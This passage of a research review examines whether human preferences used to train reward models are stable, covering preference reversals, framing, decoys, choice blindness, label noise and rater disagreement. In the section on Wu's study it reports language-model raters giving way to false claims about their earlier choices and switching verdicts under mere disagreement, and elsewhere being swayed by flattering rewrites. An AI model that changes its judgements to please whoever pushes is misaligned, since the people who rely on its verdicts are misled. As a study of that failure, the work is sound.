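They proposed that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. Selling prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below expected value, while those for the long shots averaged $3.56 above it. In the second experiment, with 49 pairs, the size of the possible loss affected choices but had no differential effect on prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but not choices.

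After the third experiment, the experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. If a student resisted, the experimenter explained how someone could exploit the inconsistency. Suppose a student values the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $8, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for $4. She is $4 poorer, owns neither bet, and could go through the same trades again. Six students changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about these trades. The other two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

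In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott describe experiments they designed to discredit these results, with controls such as paying people according to their decisions. The reversals persisted, and payment made them more common. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), attribute them mainly to people overpricing long shots. On this account, choosing and pricing may each produce a transitive ranking, but the two rankings differ.

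James Cox and Grether did reduce the number of reversals in 1996, using repeated auctions. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by a combination of random choice and the way people have to respond, so the two kinds of explanation may be compatible. But random choice alone cannot explain the lopsided figures in the table.

A developer who collects only comparisons would never notice a reversal, because reversals appear only when people also price or rate the same answers. Reversals are a problem for attempts to add information about how strongly people feel. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better of two answers. If raters anchor on whatever converts easily into money, such as time saved, their payments could imply a different ranking of some answers than their comparisons do, and it would be hard to say which ranking was right.

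### Changing the wording

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read descriptions of the same programs that gave the number of deaths instead. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

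Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. If each program had one score, about the same share of each group should have chosen the first program. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because it should affect both groups in the same way. When the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people, the effect was about half as large but still clear. Some critics deny that the two descriptions are equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. People who read it that way would have a good reason to choose differently.

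Framing can enter preference learning through the instructions or the answers. Instructions are hidden context, meaning the reward model doesn't receive them as input. If half the raters have to pick the answer with more benefits and half the one with fewer problems, the model averages over any difference this makes. It does receive the answers, so it can learn to reward their wording. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. If raters prefer answers that mention survival, the reward model will score that wording higher even though the facts are the same. Whether this is an error depends on why raters prefer it, since a frightened patient may have good reasons to want the gentler version.

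### Adding an option that nobody wants

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto studied how adding a clearly inferior product affects people's choices. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the 1982 design with phones. Some people choose between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. Others also see a third phone, which might cost $400 and have a rating of, say, 50. The third phone is worse than the second on both price and quality, but it has a higher rating than the first. Few people choose it, yet its presence makes people more likely to choose the second phone. This is the *attraction effect*, and the third phone is the *decoy*.

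The decoy effect is a bigger problem for random utility models than the red bus example, which correlated noise could explain. Adding the decoy increases the share of the phone it most resembles, but in a random utility model, adding an option can never increase the share of an existing one.

Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin questioned in 2014 how often the attraction effect occurs outside such experiments. They found that it often vanished when pictures or words replaced the numbers, for instance when people saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a quality rating. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported the same year that only 11 of their 91 attempts had produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse than one of the other two options and do not already have a strong preference between those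 two.

Both sides could be right, because it is easy to see that one option is worse than another in every respect when both are described by numbers. Someone comparing three written answers has to work this out by reading them, and the answers may differ in many ways. The attraction effect is therefore a fairly weak reason to distrust choices between answers, especially as most datasets use pairs, which have no third option to act as a decoy. It could still affect raters who rank four or more answers at once, if one is an obviously damaged version of another.

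### Cycles in one person's choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles in the choices of individuals. He used five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later one raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Students saw each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the last gamble over the first because that difference in chance was too large to ignore.

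He tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. One student made these choices:

| Pair | Choice |
|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | *a*, 75% of the time |
| *b* or *c* | *b*, 85% |
| *c* or *d* | *c*, 80% |
| *d* or *e* | *d*, 85% |
| *a* or *e* | *e*, 85% |

Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and a statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. When he later explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

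Tversky wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could occur at all, and he wrote that the experiments didn't address whether preferences are transitive in general. The results also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his criterion for a potential cycle with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps between the chances of winning.

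### Changing preferences that are always transitive

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute Tversky's definition of a preference as whatever someone chooses more than half the time. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle. But she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, which depends on the day:

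| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

These are the rankings from Condorcet's example, with days in place of voters. The advisor's preferences are transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up the advisor's choices across days.

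To test for this possibility, Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person always has a transitive ranking but may have a different one on each occasion. If she picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, she must then pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If she picks A over C only 70% of the time, she fails the test, even though her majority choices are transitive. A random utility model sets the same limit, whatever the distribution of its noise.

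Tversky's student picked *a* over *c* 70% of the time and *c* over *e* 60% of the time, so he should have picked *a* over *e* at least 30% of the time. He did so 15% of the time. With only 20 choices per pair, sampling error could easily produce a shortfall of this size. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They concluded that violations were no more common than the roughly 5% expected by chance, even though the original experimenters had often designed the options to produce cycles.

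Regenwetter and colleagues also criticize counting cycles as a measure of intransitivity. Reversing one pair in a ranking of 102 items creates one cycle of three if the items are two places apart, but 100 such cycles if they are at opposite ends. One person could therefore appear a hundred times less transitive than another, even though each reversed only one pair.

Birnbaum (2010) tested the kind of decision rule that Tversky had proposed and found that few people's choices fitted it. The debate has continued, and Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare competing explanations of intransitive choices. The evidence for lasting cycles in one person's preferences is weaker than textbook accounts of Tversky's experiment might suggest. However, data that fit changing rankings don't prove that people have rankings, because a model that lets rankings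 change can fit many patterns of choice.

This defense of transitivity does little to justify Bradley-Terry reward models. The Bradley-Terry formula requires strong stochastic transitivity, which is much stricter than the condition Regenwetter and colleagues tested. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the advisor's choices would wrongly predict an even split for each pair, as it would for Condorcet's voters. Her preferences are transitive but depend on the day, which is hidden context if the model doesn't receive it.

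### From gambles to written answers

These experiments show that certain effects can occur, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often raters are inconsistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the two bets in each pair nearly equal expected values, and Tversky selected students who seemed likely to produce cycles. Raters often face easier decisions, such as a choice between a correct answer and a wrong one. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many such judgements probably reflect stable preferences. They expect more trouble when raters judge political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice, because these questions more closely resemble those in Converse's surveys.

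The mental shortcuts people use for gambles could carry over more readily to rating answers. Suppose answer A is slightly more accurate than B, and B is slightly more accurate than C, but B is a little friendlier than A, and C is a little friendlier than B. A rater who overlooks small differences in accuracy will pick B over A and C over B because they are friendlier. If the difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to notice, she will pick A over C, which completes a cycle. The example doesn't depend on money or probabilities, but it does require her to miss the two smaller differences in accuracy and notice the larger one.

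Written answers also take longer to evaluate than gambles. People can read a bet at a glance, but a rater comparing two long answers may skim them and rely on length or formatting. Raters also rarely face the consequences of their choices. In repeated auctions, people who overprice a bet can lose money and learn from it, but experience may not correct raters' inconsistencies in the same way.

Tversky mixed the five gambles with similar ones, and his students weren't sure afterwards whether any pair had appeared more than once. His method would be hard to repeat with written answers, which are easier to remember than gambles.

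## Experiments with people who compare AI outputs

A few researchers have repeated comparisons of AI outputs or changed how people make them. Their results apply to raters more directly than results from experiments with gambles, but most of the experiments are small. Some used models as raters instead of people, or paths on a map instead of written answers.

### Asking again after three days

The simplest test of stability is to ask the same people again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test like this in a study of whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's memories of them. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and, for each one, compared an answer written with access to their personal memories and one written without it. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

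| First judgement | Same side three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

A rater with stable preferences who makes random errors could produce these figures. Someone who picks her favorite 80% of the time, independently each time, will make the same choice twice 68% of the time. Agreement should also be higher for strong preferences, as it was here, although the difference between 59% and 74% could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so outright reversals may account for only part of the remaining 32%.

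The retest therefore doesn't refute stability, but it leaves room for many slight preferences to have been improvised. Agreement could well be lower in ordinary training data. These participants judged answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs in which the memories made a large difference. They then used only the 291 strong preferences, out of 821 judgements, to test their reward model. (Larger samples of repeated ratings exist in public datasets, where Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions.)

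### Swapping the chosen answer

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they preferred. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, so people explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

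Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, participants saw one answer labeled as the one they had selected and were asked to justify choosing it. In four trials per person, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none during the task.

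One pair of answers was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that mentioned the planet Venus, then saw the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu takes such results as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. But a person with a firm preference could also miss a swap. Noticing it requires reading the displayed answer closely and remembering the chosen one, and the page offered neither the rival answer nor a label for comparison. The justifications help to separate these explanations:

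| Participant's response to the swap | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the displayed answer was the wrong one | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer on the screen | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to classify | 35.5% |

The people in the second row had apparently kept their reasons and paid little attention to the page, which suggests inattention more than an unstable preference. The third row fits Wu's interpretation better, although someone who has forgotten a real preference could also find merits in whichever answer is on the screen when asked to justify it. Language models did this sorting and it was then checked manually, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

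Some participants may also have noticed the swap but kept quiet. Nine of those who raised no objection during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu cites a 2025 study of pupil responses, which suggests that some people who appear choice-blind have noticed the swap without saying so. According to Wu, this makes no difference to training, because rating platforms don't record signs that a rater has noticed. But it does matter for deciding whether preferences are unstable. Also, an ordinary platform records each choice before anyone could swap the answers, so its data would contain the 200 original choices.

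A more direct test would show people both answers again and ask for a new choice, and Wu lists repeated testing as future work. In earlier studies that Wu cites, swapping faces affected people's later choices between faces, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. These findings are better evidence against stable preferences than a failure to notice a swap, because the manipulation changed what people chose next. Still, people may have had a preference before the manipulation changed it.

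Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as raters, none of them among the strongest models of late 2026. After a model had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but they could still read their earlier reply. When that reply contained only the choice and no reasons, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7% for DeepSeek-R1, though six models still almost always rejected the claim. Open disagreement had a much larger effect, with the typical model switching 91% of the time when Wu correctly stated its choice but called the other answer much better. Using models as raters therefore doesn't guarantee that their preferences are independent of context.

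### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To test how unreliable choices might affect reward models, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset and reversed the recorded choice in a random share of them. Wu then trained reward models from two base models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons. The *margin*, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one, fell to half its original size when about 16% of choices were reversed for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. These reversals were in addition to any errors already in the data.

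Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, fell much more slowly. For DeBERTa the losses were:

| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

At a 50% error rate, the labels contain no information and accuracy falls to chance. Wu worries that a developer who checks only accuracy would overlook a serious loss of signal at lower error rates.

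The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this difference. Suppose raters pick A over B 95% of the time, a gap of 2.9 points. If we reverse a random 10% of the labels, A wins 86% of the time and the gap shrinks to 1.8 points. A still has the higher score, so accuracy and best-of-N selection are unaffected. In RLHF with a penalty, lowering β makes up for only part of the loss, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With the same 10% of errors, a gap of 1 point shrinks to 0.78.

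Wu also found damage that rescaling the scores would not repair. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed, so the reward model was relying more on length, a superficial feature. With 10% reversed, the reward model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, although randomness in training may have caused some of these differences.

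Wu then had the reward models select the best of 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selections with the model trained on unaltered labels. The improvement over picking at random shrank as errors increased, and disappeared at 50%. The faulty models' own scores for their selections kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, but this was unavoidable because adding answers can never lower the highest score. The test measures agreement with another reward model, whose scores may not match what people would prefer.

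Errors did more harm when they followed a pattern. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu concludes that mistakes on close calls are especially harmful. But a rater with no preference would get about half of the close calls right by guessing, and this test reversed all of them, so it more closely resembles a bias that consistently pushes close calls in the wrong direction.

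### Scoring answers one at a time

Raters can score each answer separately instead of comparing two, which lets us check whether both methods pick the same winner. If each answer had one stable value for a rater, the methods should agree apart from errors and ties. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement from people for 500 pairs of answers in *Peering Through Preferences*. Raters scored answers from 1 to 7 and could choose "equal" in the comparisons.

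| Result of scores and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
| A tie in one and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as disagreement on about 60% of pairs. Most of those disagreements involve ties, which are common when answers are scored in whole numbers. Where both methods produced a winner, they disagreed on about a third of pairs.

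Some of this disagreement would occur even without a change of method. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority choice of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". The same rule gives 63% for the table. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares a single rater with a group, but they suggest that ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of the apparent inconsistency between scores and comparisons. The table is weaker evidence that the method affects people's choices than Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals, which ran mostly in one direction.

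Bansal and colleagues found a clearer effect when they evaluated trained systems. They trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on comparisons from GPT-3.5, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons could therefore overestimate their advantage over scores.

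Model raters allow a more controlled test of what each format rewards. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep its factual content unchanged. The four open models they tested changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared answers directly and in about 9% when they scored them separately.

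On pairs of equally good answers, the models gave tied scores at least 85% of the time but declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons, so scores might seem robust merely because they are coarse. But Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test with objectively correct verdicts, where one answer followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke some of them. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons but had little effect on scores. This suggests that style can mislead model raters more easily when they compare answers side by side. People might react differently, since they can also use a seven-point scale inconsistently.

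### Judging rewards or decisions

Even consistent choices can be misinterpreted if a reward model is built on a wrong assumption about what people are judging. Christiano and colleagues, who worked with clips of robots and games, assumed that people prefer the clip in which the program collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge each clip by its *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best possible behavior.

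Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move costs $1, reaching the destination pays $50, and a $1 coin lies in the opposite direction. The best achievable total from the start is $45. One clip shows the van moving twice away from the destination and collecting the coin, while the other shows it moving twice toward the destination.

| | Detour for the coin | Toward the destination |
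|---|---|---|
| Reward collected in the clip | −$1 | −$2 |
| Best further reward available | $43 | $47 |
| Best possible total after the clip | $42 | $45 |
| Regret | $3 | $0 |

If we treat each dollar as one point in the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward-collected model predicts that people choose the detour 73% of the time. The regret model predicts that they choose the direct route 95% of the time.

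Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a similar delivery game. They taught participants what each event was worth, let them practise driving the van, and then asked them to compare short paths. The final data had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the reward-collected model and 50% for guessing. The regret model therefore describes the choices better, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Among pairs of paths with the same difference in reward collected, people tended to favor the path that left the van better placed, which the reward-collected model cannot explain.

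The wrong model can also change what a system learns to do. Adding $2 to the value of every move usually leaves the reward-collected model's predictions unchanged, because the clips in a comparison usually have the same length and both totals rise equally. But each move would then earn $1 instead of costing $1, so the van would do best by driving around forever. Regret would change, because the best route would be different. When Knox and colleagues trained on the human preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often from small datasets, and both models produced it from larger ones.

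For most chat assistants the distinction has little effect, because training treats a whole answer as a single step. It could matter more when raters judge part of a conversation or a longer task. For example, asking a clarifying question provides little immediate help but may be the best decision. A rater who considers only the immediate result would mark it down, but one who considers what comes next might prefer it.

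### Influencing how people choose

If people don't choose as a model assumes, a developer can change the model or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using three experiments with the delivery game. In the first, they showed participants either each path's collected reward or its regret, without telling them to use it. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question. A neutral group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

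| Change | People per group | Moved choices toward reward collected | Moved choices toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The training for regret may have failed to carry over to a different game because it was tiring, as participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Choices in the untrained group were also already fairly close to the regret model. In a further version, where tunnels sent the van to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, but it produced a significant shift toward judging the quality of the decision instead.

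These findings count against context-independence, because the display and the question affected people's choices between the same kinds of paths. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, and say they are changing how people express their preferences without changing what people value.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had told participants what everything in the delivery game was worth. They could therefore test whether the changes made participants' choices more informative by checking how well a system trained on those choices recovered the values. In most conditions, the changes led to better driving. However, when participants learned to choose by reward collected in the same game, their choices fitted the intended model more closely but the resulting system drove worse. The researchers attribute the worse driving to the difficulty of identifying the true rewards with the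 reward-collected model.

When people compare written answers, nobody can give them the correct values beforehand. If a developer trains raters to put accuracy first and their choices then fit a score for accuracy, the fit shows that they followed instructions, not that they would have put accuracy first on their own. The training could still support good measurement if the developer openly set out to measure accuracy. A vague question such as "Which is better?" leaves each rater to decide what counts, and a precise question can remove that source of variation. Influencing raters in these ways becomes a problem when a developer presents their answers to a narrow question as people's overall preferences.

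Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people more than one question and learning from each set of answers. For example, someone may prefer winning a lottery to losing it and still think buying a ticket is a bad decision. These judgements are compatible, but pooling them into a single score could conflate them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues that found people often change their judgements when they believe they are training a system, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it the norms they want it to have. If raters do this, their choices reflect how they think an assistant should behave toward everyone, which may differ from how they would want it to answer them.

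### Order and additional answers

Order can influence people's choices even when the options are identical. Wu recalls an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people evaluated four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The effect may be much smaller for written answers, which usually differ in ways people can see. Wu randomized which side each answer appeared on, but that alone doesn't show how much order matters.

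When models compare outputs, researchers often have to correct for the order in which the outputs are shown. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed. Tripathi and colleagues also combined verdicts from both orders, and they left GPT models out of their main experiments partly because those models had a strong bias toward one position.

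Evidence on additional answers also comes from model raters. Tripathi and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models sets of three answers, then replaced one answer and checked whether the ranking of the other two reversed. It did in 7 to 17% of cases. Reversals were more common when the replaced answer came first in the list than when it came last, so position probably contributed. Any change to the text might also change the ranking when a model is nearly indifferent between two answers, and they didn't compare these reversals with the effect of, say, rewording the instructions. They also didn't design the third answer to be clearly worse than one of the others, which a test of the attraction effect would require.

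Wu, Bansal and colleagues, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues always asked people to choose between two options, so their results don't show how a third would affect the choice. This matters to developers who have raters rank several answers at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. An experiment could randomly assign people to see two answers either alone or with a damaged copy of one of them. If adding the copy raised the share of people who chose the original over the other answer from 50% to 60%, detecting the change reliably would take nearly 400 choices in each group, far more than the 75 repeated comparisons in the three-day retest.

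## Analyses of existing preference data

Few developers pay people to answer the same question twice, but some public datasets contain repeated questions by accident. In others, several people judged the same pair of answers, which shows how often raters disagree. The people who collected these data had other purposes, so most patterns in them have more than one possible explanation.

### Different scores for the same answer

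*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes about 8,000 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants scored each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

Ghafouri and colleagues used text-matching software to find 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of the pairs (20%). In 71 of those 136, the prompt or the answer was not exactly the same, and in another 21 the same text came from two different models. The remaining 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

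These 44 cases show that large changes occur, but not how often, because the analysis left out identical pairs with similar scores. (A higher figure in the same paper, that the typical participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, seems to come from a wider pool that includes different answers to the same prompt. People have good reason to score those differently.)

It is also unclear how much time separated the two scores. After the first turn of each conversation, PRISM showed participants two answers generated by the same model. A short reply such as "You're welcome!" could easily have been identical both times, so some of the 44 pairs may have appeared side by side on one screen. Someone who scores identical text differently on one screen is inconsistent, but that is weak evidence about whether preferences last. A follow-up with PRISM participants two years later is a better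 test of that.

### Four classes of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four classes, which they think developers should handle differently:

| Class | Example from PRISM | Share of the 44 | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no underlying preference | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed while answering | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
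| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

The researchers assigned the classes by reading each exchange and asking, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar formulas as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from the method, since a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking and that other people might classify the borderline cases differently.

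The greeting's scores could also have a more mundane explanation. Someone might give it 50 because it is ordinary, and later 100 because nothing is wrong with it. That person would be using the slider inconsistently, but might still choose the polite greeting over a rude one every time. Comparisons could therefore be more consistent than these scores suggest.

The PRISM repeats provide little support for Ghafouri and colleagues' view that judgements about values are especially unstable, because only four of the 44 concerned ethical or political content. People probably repeat greetings more often than questions about insurrection, so the sample can't show which kind of judgement is less stable.

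### Rating the harm of similar requests

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were deliberately borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in this dataset, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings. Of these, 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points.

That percentage overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs differed in substance. In one pair, for example, one request was about how a school records grades and the other was about what personal details the school keeps. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave the higher score to the request that the researchers considered more harmful.

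The other three pairs are a better test of context-independence, since the researchers judged them to be the same request in different words:

| Subject of the requests | Average ratings | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |

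One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The change in wording also shifted the average by 15 points, which independent errors are unlikely to cause. For the app requests, many raters scored the two versions differently but the averages hardly moved, as one would expect if people were unsure and made errors in both directions. But one version specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for "detailed steps", so a careful rater could have seen a real difference. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

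### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

PluriHarms raters rarely rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not measure each rater's consistency directly. Instead, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rates requests on the same theme similarly.

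The more consistent half of raters, by this measure, gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased toward leniency and doesn't cancel out like random error. They also simulated panels of five raters, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests, but their appendix gives 17 of the 150, or 11%. Using only the less consistent raters reversed 11 verdicts, some of which may be on the same requests. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the 150, which nearly matches the reported 18.6%.

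A bigger problem is that the measure can make careful raters appear to have weak preferences. Suppose one person rates five requests about privacy at 90, 85, 90, 95 and 90 because the subject alarms her. Another rates them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from innocent to dangerous. If the second person makes equally fine distinctions on every theme, her ratio will be close to 1, which the researchers interpret as weak or absent preferences. Yet Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at different levels of harm, so the second person may be the more careful rater. "Consistent" people may give higher ratings partly because people who react to the theme tend to be strict.

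Picking a random half of the raters would also reverse some verdicts on borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted the inconsistency measure, so a developer could not use these characteristics to screen raters in advance.

### Whether better noise models would be enough

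One reply to these findings is that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable raters. A Bradley-Terry model can include a separate error rate for each person, and more elaborate versions can include the effects of particular questions or wordings. On this view, the four classes are just different kinds of noise that a large enough model could account for.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that the classes need different treatment, because a constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, contains some information about values. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction.

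The second part of this answer is less convincing than the first. A model can give each rater a personal level of strictness, which would account for some people being 13 points more lenient than others. In a comparison, leniency that applies equally to both answers cancels out. But no model can learn how a rater responds to new wording from data in which each rater sees each question once. Both the noise modellers and their critics therefore need data in which raters answer some questions more than once.

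Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that adding 5% to a $5,000 rating job would cost $250.

### How often raters disagree

Agreement between people varies a good deal from one dataset to another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites earlier studies that found 81% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat assistants, and 66% on Arena's comparisons. Two raters who share a favorite will agree 81% of the time if each picks it 89% of the time, and 66% of the time if each picks it 78% of the time. These rates alone therefore don't rule out one shared preference with noise.

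In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several raters for each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers from 1 to 5. Not counting pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, or just over 30% of the two datasets together. Raters had strong preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

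Noise could produce numbers like these too. If four raters all prefer the same answer but each makes a mistake 10% of the time, at least one of them will dissent on 34% of pairs. To find out whether the disagreements were mistakes, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
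| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

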